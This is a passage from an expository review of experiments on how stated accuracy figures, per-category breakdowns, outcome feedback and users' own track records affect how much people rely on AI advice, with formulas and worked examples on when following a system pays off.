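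Adding that 50% accuracy "means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times" largely removed the effect. People who saw this explanation followed the model about 10% less than people who saw the percentage alone, and not detectably more or less than people who saw no figure. The explanation also made their judgments less accurate, but only because the model was in fact much better than 50%. If the figure had been true, people who could only guess would have been just as accurate ignoring the model.

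In the speed-dating experiment, a stated accuracy of 60% or 70% did not make people more compliant, so giving a figure may not always have that effect. Perhaps people are more easily swayed when judging reviews, because most have some idea of what makes a date go well but very little idea of how to recognize a fake review. Neither experiment tested this explanation. A provider could use the "5 out of 10" wording before the question is settled, since it takes no extra effort.

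He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used analogies to try to make a percentage meaningful. They asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications, before and after seeing a system's advice. One group saw only the advice. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. The third group read the same figure and was told that the system was about as reliable as the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains.

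Neither the figure nor the analogies detectably changed how often people followed the advice. Final decisions were right 54% of the time with advice alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with the figure and an analogy, so the analogies appear to have made decisions worse. Participants could have gained a lot from the advice, since the system was right on seven of the ten applications and people in a pilot study were right only 43% of the time without it.

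Participants who knew the subject of their analogy well said that they understood the system better, and found the analogy more useful, than those who didn't. But familiarity with the subject had no detectable effect on reliance or accuracy. He and colleagues conclude that understanding a figure better doesn't necessarily lead people to use it better. This is plausible, but they only asked participants about their understanding and did not test it. Of the 57 participants who disliked the analogies, 14 said that the percentage was clear enough by itself.

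In a follow-up, 248 other people worked through 12 applications and saw each of the three analogies for four of them. They knew much more about weather forecasts than about French trains, but relied on the system about as much with either analogy. One analogy worked about as well as another, but because everyone saw analogies throughout, the follow-up can't show whether they work better or worse than a bare percentage.

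He and colleagues suspect that their participants followed the system too little because they overestimated their own skill. This would fit the speed-dating results, where people followed the model more after seeing their own score and the model's. But the loan study did not measure how good people thought they were, so this explanation is a guess. A simpler possibility is that participants did not find 75% impressive. The researchers tested no other figure, and in the speed-dating experiment the stated accuracy had to be at least 90% to make a clear difference before people had seen the model's results.

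### More information about the system

A provider might respond to these weak results by telling users more. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) tested this with 175 adults, who told similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and judged which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. They answered some questions alone. On others they saw a model's recommendation by itself, with four short optional videos, or with the same videos as required viewing. The videos covered the model's design, its training data, its accuracy on that kind of question, and its output for the current question.

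The researchers chose the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong. Participants scored about 36 percentage points lower on questions with a wrong recommendation than on comparable ones without advice. The videos did not reduce this gap. Among people who watched the video about accuracy, how often they followed the model was unrelated to the accuracy figure in the video, which ranged from 72% to 93%.

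According to the abstract, all four kinds of information made people trust the recommendations more, but the detailed results are less clear. Compulsory videos raised the share of recommendations that people followed by 8 percentage points on the crowd task and by 3.7 points on the animal task, and only the first increase was statistically significant. The evidence for each kind of video comes from comparing cases in which people had watched it with cases in which they hadn't. Some people had chosen whether to watch, and those who chose to watch may have differed from the rest in other ways.

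With that reservation, the results are discouraging. People who had watched any one of the four videos more often followed wrong recommendations that looked normal, and each difference was statistically significant. People followed wrong recommendations less often when there was a warning sign, such as a dark photograph or very low probabilities for both animals, but the videos did not detectably help them reject these. Only participants who knew more mathematics or machine learning showed signs of using the video about the model's output to do so, and most of the differences within these groups were not significant.

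The experiment was harsher than ordinary use because the accuracy videos described how the models did on a wider set of test questions than the participants saw. A participant who heard "89%" and followed the model accordingly was wrong about half the time, through no fault of her own. The same can happen outside the laboratory if a user's cases are harder than the test cases. A stated figure may then lead her to follow bad advice more often.

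### One number for every case

In the fake-review experiment, people who saw the 87% figure followed the model's correct verdicts more often than its wrong ones. The figure was the same for every review, so it can't have shown them which verdicts to doubt. The difference was also statistically significant among people who saw randomly highlighted words, so it more likely came from the participants' own reading of the reviews.

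A single figure can help with a broader decision, which is whether to follow the system at all when one disagrees with it. For that, the user also needs some idea of her own accuracy. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the system is right with probability a and the user with probability u, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the probability that it is the system is

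a(1 − u) / [a(1 − u) + u(1 − a)]

This is more than one half whenever a is greater than u. A user with no other information should therefore switch to the system's answer every time if the system is more accurate than she is, and never if it is less accurate. The speed-dating participants seem to have applied the right test by comparing the model's score with their own. For someone who is right 60% of the time, a system with the same accuracy will be right in half of the disagreements, a system with an accuracy of 75% in 67% of them, and one with an accuracy of 90% in 86%. In the 100-question example, where the system was 80% accurate and the user 64%, the formula gives 69%, close to the actual 28 out of 40 (70%).

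Participants in the loan study were far from following this rule. Someone who was right 43% of the time, as the pilot participants were, could expect a system that is right 70% of the time to be right in about 76% of their disagreements, if their mistakes were unrelated. The participants switched to the system's answer in only about four disagreements out of ten. Seeing an accuracy figure would probably have improved their decisions if it had led them to switch more often, even if they had chosen the extra cases at random.

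If they had switched every time, however, they would also have given up their own answer in the 24% of disagreements where they were right. They can't use the formula to find those cases, because it gives the same 76% for every application. To know when to keep their own answer, users need information that varies from case to case, or at least from one kind of case to another.

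## Breaking the record down by type of task

A report that gives a separate accuracy figure for each type of task can help users decide when to keep their own answer. Suppose an app labels plants as native or introduced. It is right on 95% of 200 flowering plants and 50% of 100 seedlings, or 80% overall. Its user is right 70% of the time on both groups.

| What the user does | Right on 200 plants in flower | Right on 100 seedlings | Total |
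|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the app | 140 | 70 | 210 (70%) |
| Always follows it | 190 | 50 | 240 (80%) |
| Follows it only on plants in flower | 190 | 70 | 260 (87%) |

If she knows only the overall 80%, her best choice is to follow the app every time. With the breakdown, she gets another 20 answers right, although she is no better at identifying plants than before. If her mistakes and the app's are unrelated, they will disagree on 114 plants, and the app will be right about 72 of them. Following it only on plants in flower improves her discrimination, because she accepts 57 of those 72 correct answers (79%) but only 7 of the 42 wrong ones (17%).

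In general, if category k makes up a share wₖ of the cases, and the system's accuracy there is aₖ and the user's uₖ, then choosing category by category beats always following the system by

Σ wₖ × max(0, uₖ − aₖ)

In the example, the gain is one third of 20 points, or about 7 points. If the app were right on 82.5% of plants in flower and 75% of seedlings, its overall accuracy would still be 80%, but the gain would be zero, because the user should follow the app on both. A breakdown helps her decide only if it separates cases where the system is better from cases where she is better.

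### Telling people where a model tends to fail

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested a breakdown that a second model produced. Their 272 participants judged whether people in California earned more or less than $80,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and working hours. Most participants also had advice from a model that was right 80% of the time. To find out where this model went wrong, the researchers trained the second model, a decision tree, on a record of the first model's right and wrong predictions. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of simple questions. Each branch ends in a group of similar people, for whom the researchers could calculate the first model's accuracy.

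The tree had 517 nodes, so participants saw only one line from it with each prediction, such as "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%". After ten practice cases, they made 40 decisions for a bonus and learned after each one whether they were right. The table gives each group's average score. It also compares each group's odds of following advice (how often people followed it for each time they didn't) with those of the group that saw advice alone.

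| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 78.0% | – | – |
| Advice alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Advice and the overall 80% | 79.6% | 1.3 times as high | 1.3 times as high |
| Advice and the model's confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 times as high | 0.9 times as high |
| Advice, the overall 80% and the accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 times as high | 0.8 times as high |

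The overall figure raised the odds of following right and wrong advice by about the same amount, though only the increase for right advice was statistically significant. The figure for similar people more than doubled the odds of following right advice and did not detectably change the odds of following wrong advice, as one would hope from a breakdown. The confidence score did about as well. Only the groups shown the confidence score or the figure for similar people performed significantly better than people without advice, whom the researchers had recruited in a separate batch.

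The benefit depended on whether the figure was a good guide to the case at hand. The model was wrong in 8 of the 40 cases, which the researchers chose so that the figure was below 80% in four and misleadingly high in the other four. When the figure for similar people was low, participants' odds of following the wrong advice were 45% lower than with advice alone. When it was high, their odds were 88% higher. The tree was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the model would be right.

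Behzad and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the figure for similar people calibrated trust slightly better than the confidence score. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed wrong advice, and the confidence group had the higher average score. The researchers had also picked cases in which both numbers fell on the same side of 80%, so the groups were unlikely to differ much.

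A breakdown can also describe its categories in words. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave each of 225 people one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Each person worked on 30 cases. The researchers made up the AI's answers so that they were right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five in one weak category and one of five in another. For the hotel reviews, the weak categories were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answers and read that it was 90% accurate, and some also saw a warning on each case from a weak category that gave the AI's accuracy for that category.

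On the review and bird tasks, people with warnings did better than people who worked alone. But they didn't do detectably better overall on any task than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. On the satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

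The warnings helped most clearly when people had to tell apart two similar woodpeckers. People did this quite well alone and worse when they saw the AI's answers, and the warnings reversed that decline. With the fake reviews, warnings made no detectable difference in the weak categories, even though anyone who reversed the AI's verdict on the reviews with many exclamation marks would have been right four times out of five. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know whether to override the AI. A warning may not help people much if they have no better answer themselves.

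The researchers also report that when warnings marked the cases where the AI was weak, people relied on it more in ordinary cases. This makes sense, because the lack of a warning suggests that the AI is not especially weak on that case. But in those ordinary cases, the differences from people who saw no warnings were not statistically significant. The warnings also did not detectably change how much people said they trusted the AI.

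Users can also learn about weak categories before they start. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that finds types of case in which people rely on an AI too much or too little. A language model then described each type in plain words, and participants studied these rules in training. The training raised accuracy by 5.2% when people looked for traffic lights in noisy road images, but had no effect when they answered multiple-choice questions. People did worse on the questions when they were shown the recommendations without the training.

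### How beliefs carry over between tasks

Without separate figures, users have to work out for themselves what an assistant is good at. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how they do this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Each of 240 people worked with the same simulated assistant on ten grammar checks, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, so these rates don't describe any real product. For each task, participants either answered themselves or left the answer to the assistant. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

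People carried part of their estimate of the assistant's accuracy from one task to the next. When someone's final estimate was 10 points higher in one task, their starting estimate in the next was about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. Someone who finished the picture questions believing the assistant was right 90% of the time would therefore start the grammar task with an estimate about 9 to 13 points higher than someone who believed it was right 60% of the time.

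Biswas and colleagues compare this with a rational person who resets her beliefs completely between unrelated tasks. That standard is debatable, since the same system answers in every task and its success in one might reasonably be evidence about how it will do in another. A tendency among some people to give high estimates for everything may explain part of the result, but it can't explain all of it. The researchers assigned the order of tasks at random, and when the analysis left out people's beliefs, the assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the starting estimate.

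Within each task, the researchers compared changes in belief with Bayes' rule. Their benchmark treats a starting belief as if it came from S earlier cases. If b is the benchmark's current estimate, and y is 1 when the assistant's tth answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the estimate should change by

(y − b)/(S + t)

The researchers worked out S by asking participants what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Someone who starts at 60% and would go up to 64% after a right answer has an S of 9, because 0.4/(9 + 1) is 0.04. Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark step (a ratio of 0.52). The strictest analysis used only 3,430 changes because it left out people whose answers to the hypothetical questions failed quality checks. Looser rules gave similar ratios, between 0.47 and 0.49.

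Users can therefore carry over a belief about the assistant's accuracy from a different type of task and be slow to correct it. That belief affects how much they rely on the assistant, since participants who thought it more accurate left more answers to it. The researchers suggest showing a reliability indicator for each type of task but did not test one. It might be most useful at the start of a new task, because in the speed-dating experiments a stated accuracy figure influenced people most before they had seen any results.

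### Learning from the system's mistakes

Another approach is to let users discover a system's weaknesses by examining its mistakes. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants judged ten reviews with help from a model, worked through eight practice reviews, and then judged ten more with the model's help. The model was right on eight of the ten reviews each time, and it highlighted the words that had most influenced its verdict. During the practice, about three quarters of the participants "debugged" the model by correcting its highlights and marking its verdict as right or wrong, and then learned what they had missed. The others judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

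After debugging, people's share of correct decisions fell from 67% to 63%, and their switch fraction fell from 34% to 28%. When they were wrong and the model was right, they accepted its correction 30% of the time, down from 38%. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 61% of the time, down from 64%. They had become more reluctant to follow the model but no better at judging when to follow it. Their estimates of its accuracy did not improve either, staying at about 60%.

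The debugging may not have caused the decline. When the researchers compared changes in reliance across all the groups, including people who had not debugged, they found no significant difference. Tiredness may have contributed, since the study took 51 minutes on average.

He et al. suspect that seeing the model's weaknesses early gave people a bad impression of it. The practice reviews may also have misled people, because the model was wrong on half of them but only a fifth of the others. Anyone who took them as typical would have concluded that the model did no better than chance. A provider that shows users examples of failure should also say how common such failures are.

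### Choosing the categories

A category is useful only if the user can recognize it before she judges the answer. She can see whether a plant is in flower, but a record broken down by species doesn't help if she needs the app to name the species. The provider could instead group cases by the app's answer and report, for example, that the app is right 91% of the time when it answers "oak". Users are not reliable at finding categories themselves. In an earlier experiment that Mozannar and colleagues describe, participants wrote their own descriptions of where an AI was weak or strong, and only half of the descriptions were accurate. Participants who wrote accurate ones performed better. Behzad and colleagues had software place each case in a group instead, but then a user can't easily check whether the "similar individuals" are similar in a way that matters.

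The number of categories matters too. Cabrera and colleagues warn that people start to ignore messages that appear continuously, and that too much detail can make people worse at noticing errors. They recommend short, actionable descriptions that cover only common or serious failures. None of these experiments establishes how many categories people will read.

Every extra category also leaves fewer cases for each figure. With 600 scored cases and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 3 points either way. If those cases are divided equally among 20 categories, each has 30 cases and a margin of about 14 points. Even if the system were truly 80% accurate in every category, there would be a 72% chance that at least one category showed 67% or less. A user who is right 70% of the time might then stop following the system in that category, which would lower their accuracy there from 80%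 to 70%.

The provider can reduce this risk by scoring extra cases from small categories, as long as it gives them less weight in the overall figure. About 250 cases bring the margin down to 5 points. It can also merge categories that users should treat the same way. An app that is right on 92% of trees and 90% of shrubs can report one figure for "woody plants", but merging seedlings with plants in flower would hide the difference that made the breakdown useful. Mozannar and colleagues' algorithm sets sensible requirements. Each type of case must make up a minimum share of the data, the same decision about whether to use the AI must be right for most of its cases, and teaching the rule must be expected to bring a minimum improvement. The provider should test its chosen categories on fresh cases, because searching through enough groupings will turn up weak spots that are due only to chance.

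A standard statistical remedy is to pull the figures for small categories towards the overall average. If the system was right on x of n cases in a category, and its overall accuracy is p, the adjusted figure is

(x + mp)/(n + m)

This treats the overall record as m extra cases in the category, much as the benchmark in the assistant experiment treats a starting belief as S earlier cases. The choice of m depends on how much the categories' true accuracies differ. If their standard deviation is τ and the overall accuracy is p, a suitable value is p(1 − p)/τ² − 1. With an overall accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, m is 15. A category with 20 right answers out of 30 then moves from 67% to 71%, just above the accuracy of the user in the example. A category with 150 out of 300 moves only from 50% to 51%.

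The adjustment makes false alarms less likely, but it also makes real weaknesses look smaller. A category with 15 right answers out of 30 would appear as 60%, even if the system really is right only half the time there. Where mistakes can be dangerous, as in identifying wild mushrooms, the provider should print the raw count beside the adjusted figure.

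## Learning from outcomes, one answer at a time

A user who has no figures from the provider, or doesn't believe them, can try to keep her own record. She asks the plant app for a name, looks the plant up later, and remembers whether the app was right. This requires outcome feedback, which means learning the correct answer after making a decision. Such feedback often comes late or never, so it matters how much people can learn about a system without it.

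### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four experiments on this with chat assistants. Participants first answered two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, one at a time, and could change their answer after each conversation. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, which gave it a track record. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer.

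| Experiment and adviser | Question in the fifth conversation | Outcome feedback | Followed an adviser that had always been right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, AI | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, AI | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, AI | One the participant had right and was sure about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
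| Third, AI | One the participant had right and was sure about | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Fourth, AI | One the participant was sure about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Fourth, human | One the participant was sure about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When people received feedback, they followed an adviser with a perfect record more often than one that had always been wrong, but without feedback the record made no detectable difference. The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants could have differed in other ways, but the third assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern. The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers.

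Following the adviser more did not always help participants. In the third experiment, the adviser's last answer was always wrong. Two thirds of the people who had seen its perfect record until then gave up a correct answer they had been sure about, compared with 38% of those who had had four equally helpful conversations without feedback. Seeing outcomes protected people from a bad adviser but made them more likely to follow a good adviser's first mistake. In the first experiment, the last answer was right about half the time whatever the adviser's record, so following the better adviser brought no advantage there either. These experiments show that people use outcomes to decide how far to follow an adviser, but they were not designed to show whether people make better decisions as a result.

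Four outcomes also give little evidence of how accurate an adviser is. An adviser that tosses a coin has about a 6% chance of getting four two-option questions right. The chance is 41% for an adviser that is right 80% of the time, and 81% for one that is right 95% of the time. A participant who has seen four right answers can be fairly sure that the adviser isn't guessing, but can't tell whether it is good or excellent.

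People did notice some of the errors without feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the second experiment, they accepted 83% of its answers if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Afterwards they rated the adviser that was always right as making fewer mistakes. But this didn't affect what they did in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers without being sure that the adviser was unreliable.

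Their design may have made learning harder than it is in ordinary use. Every adviser agreed with the participant in two of the first four conversations and disagreed in the other two, and participants had been wrong about half of the questions, so they could not judge an adviser's accuracy from how often they agreed. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, people who guessed the years of historical events learned how good their advisers were even without feedback. A date that is centuries out is easy to recognise as wrong, whereas the wrong answer to a two-option question can look as plausible as the right one.

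### AI advisers and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online took advice from either a language model or another participant, and all received feedback. Over all five conversations, they ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, before having any track record, the figures were 83% for the model and 50% for the human.

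The human advisers were at a disadvantage because they were not experts and the researchers assigned them answers at random, so in almost half of the conversations they had to argue against what they believed. A good record detectably helped the model but not the people. One possible reason is that people explained even correct answers badly. When they argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. Feedback could confirm that such an adviser had been right, but the adviser's explanation gave little reason to expect another correct answer.

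In the first conversation, 83% of people followed the model, which left little room for a good record to raise the rate. That figure combines people whose adviser went on to be right every time with people whose adviser was right half the time. In the last conversation, 90% of those who had seen a perfect record followed the model, which was not significantly more. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. However, an exploratory comparison did find a significant increase when it took the starting figure, 74%, only from the group whose adviser was right half the time. It used that group because the last answer was also right about half the time. A good record may therefore still make people more likely to follow the model.

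Only the first three experiments tested what happens without feedback, and they used students from one American university. The participants had no financial reason to get the answers right, and five short conversations in one session do not represent months of use well. The difference between real assistants is also far smaller than the difference between an adviser that is always right and one that is always wrong, so users would need to see many more outcomes to tell assistants apart.

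### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

When people can't find out whether a system was right, they tend to judge it by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021) demonstrated this with the speed-dating task in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. In their first experiment, 301 people made 20 predictions of a kind that people usually feel sure about, without learning which predictions were right. They were divided into three groups, and each group saw a model that was right on 14 of the 20. The researchers arranged the model's answers so that it agreed with the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of cases, depending on the group.

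All three groups then saw the same advice on ten cases that people usually find difficult. People whose model had always agreed with the majority switched to its answer more often than those whose model had agreed 40% of the time (d = 0.49). They also thought it was more accurate, although the models had performed equally well. The trend was the same whether the advice on the difficult cases was right or wrong.

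Agreement is a good guide only if people are usually right when they feel sure. Otherwise, a user who judges a system by how often it agrees with her will overrate it if it shares her mistakes and underrate it if it could correct them. The majority was wrong on six of the 20 cases in this experiment. In the adviser experiments, for which the researchers chose difficult questions, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

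In another experiment with 402 people, Lu and Yin varied whether people's agreements and disagreements with the model came on cases they felt sure about or unsure about. Disagreement on cases they felt sure about lowered reliance, but only among people who had also agreed with the model on such cases. People who had mostly agreed with it when they were unsure showed no detectable change in reliance when it contradicted their confident answers. Someone who is unsure of most of her answers might therefore overlook a useful warning. This result is less certain than the first, because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the model and the researchers had to exclude about a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable.

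The remaining experiment, with 466 people, used the same 20 confident cases but then showed participants that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. After seeing this summary, people relied more on the more accurate model, and how often it had agreed with them no longer made a detectable difference overall. Among people who saw the 80% figure, those whose model had agreed with them less seemed to follow it slightly more, but this difference was not significant.

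Lu and Yin suspect that these people had begun to doubt themselves, and such doubts would have been reasonable. Suppose the model was right on 16 of the 20 cases and agreed with a user on only 10. Each case has two possible answers, so she was wrong whenever she disagreed with the model and it was right. She got at most 14 right, fewer than the model. If they had agreed on 16 cases, she could have got anywhere from 12 to 20 right. A user who remembers how often she disagreed with a system can therefore learn something about her own accuracy from a summary of the system's accuracy.

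### More reliance and slightly better predictions

A summary gives people one result for many cases. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) studied feedback after every case and compared it with explanations. In two experiments, 800 and 711 people estimated how likely each of ten couples was to want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate for each couple and could revise their own. Some learned after each revision what the couple had done. Some also saw a chart of the factors that mattered most to the AI, either in general or for that couple.

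The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and moves to 60% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Outcome feedback raised this weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by about half as much or less, and the effect was statistically significant for only one type of chart in one experiment.

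Feedback improved the estimates much less than it increased reliance. It reduced participants' errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, where the reduction was not significant.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that improved after the AI's advice | 57% | 57% |
| Average change in error for those | −31% | −43% |
| Estimates that got worse | 21% | 23% |
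| Average change in error for those | +62% | +72% |
| Overall change in error | −15% | −19% |

With feedback, good advice helped people more and bad advice hurt them more, but the shares of estimates that improved and worsened barely changed. Feedback therefore seems to have moved people closer to the AI's estimates in general, with little sign that it helped them tell good estimates from bad ones. They still benefited because the AI was, on average, more accurate than they were.

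Seeing outcomes raised reliance in these experiments, whereas in the adviser experiments it mostly lowered reliance on bad advisers. How much people trusted the AI at first may explain the difference. In the third adviser experiment, some participants received a one-line hint from an AI instead of a conversation. In the groups with feedback, these participants accepted about 30% of the first hints that contradicted them, while people who had a conversation accepted between 61% and 74% of the first such answers. Outcomes can raise trust more when people start with a bare prediction, but they can do little except reduce it when an assistant's arguments have already convinced most people.

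### How much one error counts

People who keep their own record may give some outcomes too much weight. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, even when an algorithm would serve them better than their own judgment. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. An exploratory analysis by Ahn and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. People generally relied on the AI more from one couple to the next, but they relied on it less after a case where following it had made their estimate worse. People who received no feedback showed neither change.

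Yang, Schemanske and Searle measured trust after every outcome in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then tried to pick the one they had seen from each of 40 pairs. An automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time suggested an answer for each pair. Participants then made a final choice, learned whether it was right, and rated their trust in the aid. The aid's failures lowered trust more than its successes raised it.

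This difference doesn't by itself show that people overreact, because a rational person who expects a system to be right should be more surprised by an error than by a success. Suppose someone believes that a system is right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen nine cases. Under the version of Bayes' rule described earlier, she should raise her estimate by 2 percentage points after a right answer and lower it by 8 after a wrong one. If the system is right 80% of the time, these changes cancel out on average. She would be overreacting to failures only if a failure changed her estimate more than four times as much as a success did.

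Other reactions in the experiment are harder to defend. Participants lost more trust after the aid made a mistake if their own final answer was also wrong, although the aid had made the same kind of mistake either way. The researchers call this outcome bias. Participants also gained more trust after the aid was right if they had first chosen the wrong picture. This is reasonable when deciding whether to take the aid's advice, because the aid has just corrected them, but it is a poor way to estimate how often the aid is right. The experiment measured trust rather than reliance, so it can't show how much these reactions affect what people do.

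A run of confident errors can have a lasting effect on how users judge an AI's answers. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the truth. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong despite high confidence scores. This group later bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group.

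The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. A single one did not significantly lower people's bets. After five, people were still betting less than the control group in the last 20 questions, at 5.3 cents against 6.8. By then they were judging 90% of the answers correctly, close to the control group's 92%. They seem to have become able to tell good answers from bad again before they were willing to bet on their judgment. Participants could also bet that the AI was wrong, so a low bet indicates uncertainty about the AI and not necessarily a refusal to follow it.

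There is also good evidence that people are not generally averse to systems that err. In the first adviser experiment, 61% of people followed an AI that had just been wrong four times in a row, well above the roughly 40% the researchers expected by chance. This share fell to 21%, which was not reliably above chance, only when people were sure of their own answer. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues in which an assistant worked on three kinds of task, people changed their estimates of its accuracy only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule.

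Errors had strong effects in the speed-dating, picture and betting experiments, where trust or reliance fell most when the error had spoiled the participant's own result or cost them money. The students in the adviser experiment had nothing to lose. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between the studies, but they differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

### A summary or one case at a time

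In principle, a summary should help people who give too much weight to the latest error. Suppose a user estimates a system's accuracy at 80% after seeing it get 40 of 50 answers right, and then moves her estimate a fifth of the way towards each new outcome. One more error takes her estimate to 64%. If she is right 70% of the time herself, she will now ignore a system that is more accurate than she is, at least until its next correct answer raises her estimate to 71%. A summary of all 51 answers would have shown 78% accuracy, and she would have kept following the system.

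No experiment appears to have compared the later decisions of people who saw the outcome of each case with those of people who saw only a summary of the same cases. Lu and Yin compared people who saw different summaries, and Ahn and colleagues compared case-by-case feedback with no feedback. Both studies used speed dates, but they measured reliance differently and gave participants different advice, so comparing their results can't show which format works better.

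The income-prediction experiment by Behzad and colleagues comes closer. All participants learned after each case whether they were right, and those who also saw the model's overall accuracy scored less than one percentage point higher than those who saw its advice without that figure. The overall figure therefore added little to individual outcomes, but no group saw the figure without the outcomes. The model also had no sudden run of errors, so the experiment couldn't show whether the figure helps people keep such a run in proportion.

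A summary can mislead people too. In the speed-dating experiments with a feedback screen halfway through, people relied heavily on a result from only 20 cases. A summary of a short unlucky period could therefore produce the same overreaction as a few memorable errors. A summary also doesn't show which answers were wrong. Someone who sees each outcome can notice that the plant app keeps failing on seedlings, although people who studied a model's mistakes in the fake-review experiment did not get better at spotting them.

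In the betting game, the accuracy shown in a summary would depend heavily on which answers it covered. The rules imply that a participant who saw five confident errors would also see about 14 right answers with a confidence score above 70%, most of them after the errors. By the end, a summary of all these confident answers, right and wrong, would show about 14 right out of 19, or 74%. A summary of only those from the last 45 questions would show about 12 out of 12. The first summary might leave people too cautious about a fault that had disappeared, while the second would hide a fault that could return.

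A provider can combine the two formats. After a mistake, the plant app could show the message "This one was wrong. Of the last 50 names, 41 were correct." The user would learn about the error while she still remembered the plant, and would also see how unusual it was. Researchers could test whether this helps by giving several groups the same 50 answers, with a cluster of errors near the end for half of the participants, and varying only whether people see individual outcomes, a summary or both. They would need to count separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

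## Setting the system's record beside the user's own

A system's accuracy figure helps a user decide whether to follow the system only if she has some idea of how well she would do without it. The alternative is generally her own judgement, though it can also be a field guide, a colleague or another system. Performance reports rarely include the accuracy of that alternative, so users have to estimate it themselves, and their estimates are often wrong.

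One reason to show users their own record beside the system's is that they notice the system's mistakes more easily than their own. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 two-option questions correctly and the user answers 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 26 questions, of which the system will get 18 right and the user 8. If the user never learns the correct answers and always trusts her own, she will count 26 mistakes by the system and none by herself, when the system made 10 and she made 20.

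### Choosing oneself over a better aid

Around 2000, Mary Dzindolet, Linda Pierce, Hall Beck and their colleagues studied this problem with photographs of terrain. Students looked at about 200 slides and said whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. They saw an automated aid's answer only after giving their own. At the end, the students chose whether their pay would depend on their own decisions or on the aid's.

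Moes and colleagues told participants that the aid had made half as many errors as the participants had, and 67% still chose to ignore it. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, 83% of participants preferred their own decisions to those of a superior aid. If someone was wrong on 20% of the slides, an aid with half as many errors would be right on 90% instead of 80%, so she would give up one correct answer in nine by relying on herself.

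Participants in the experiment by Moes and colleagues could see how the two records compared, so ignorance of the records can't explain their choice. Participants in this line of research gave reasons that included mistakes they had seen the aid make. Dzindolet and other colleagues reported in 2003 that people who had seen an aid err came to distrust even a reliable aid, unless they knew why it might err. Knowing why made people rely on the aid more, even when it didn't deserve their trust. A provider that shows users a favourable comparison may therefore also need to explain the mistakes they remember, but a good explanation can make a poor system look better than it is.

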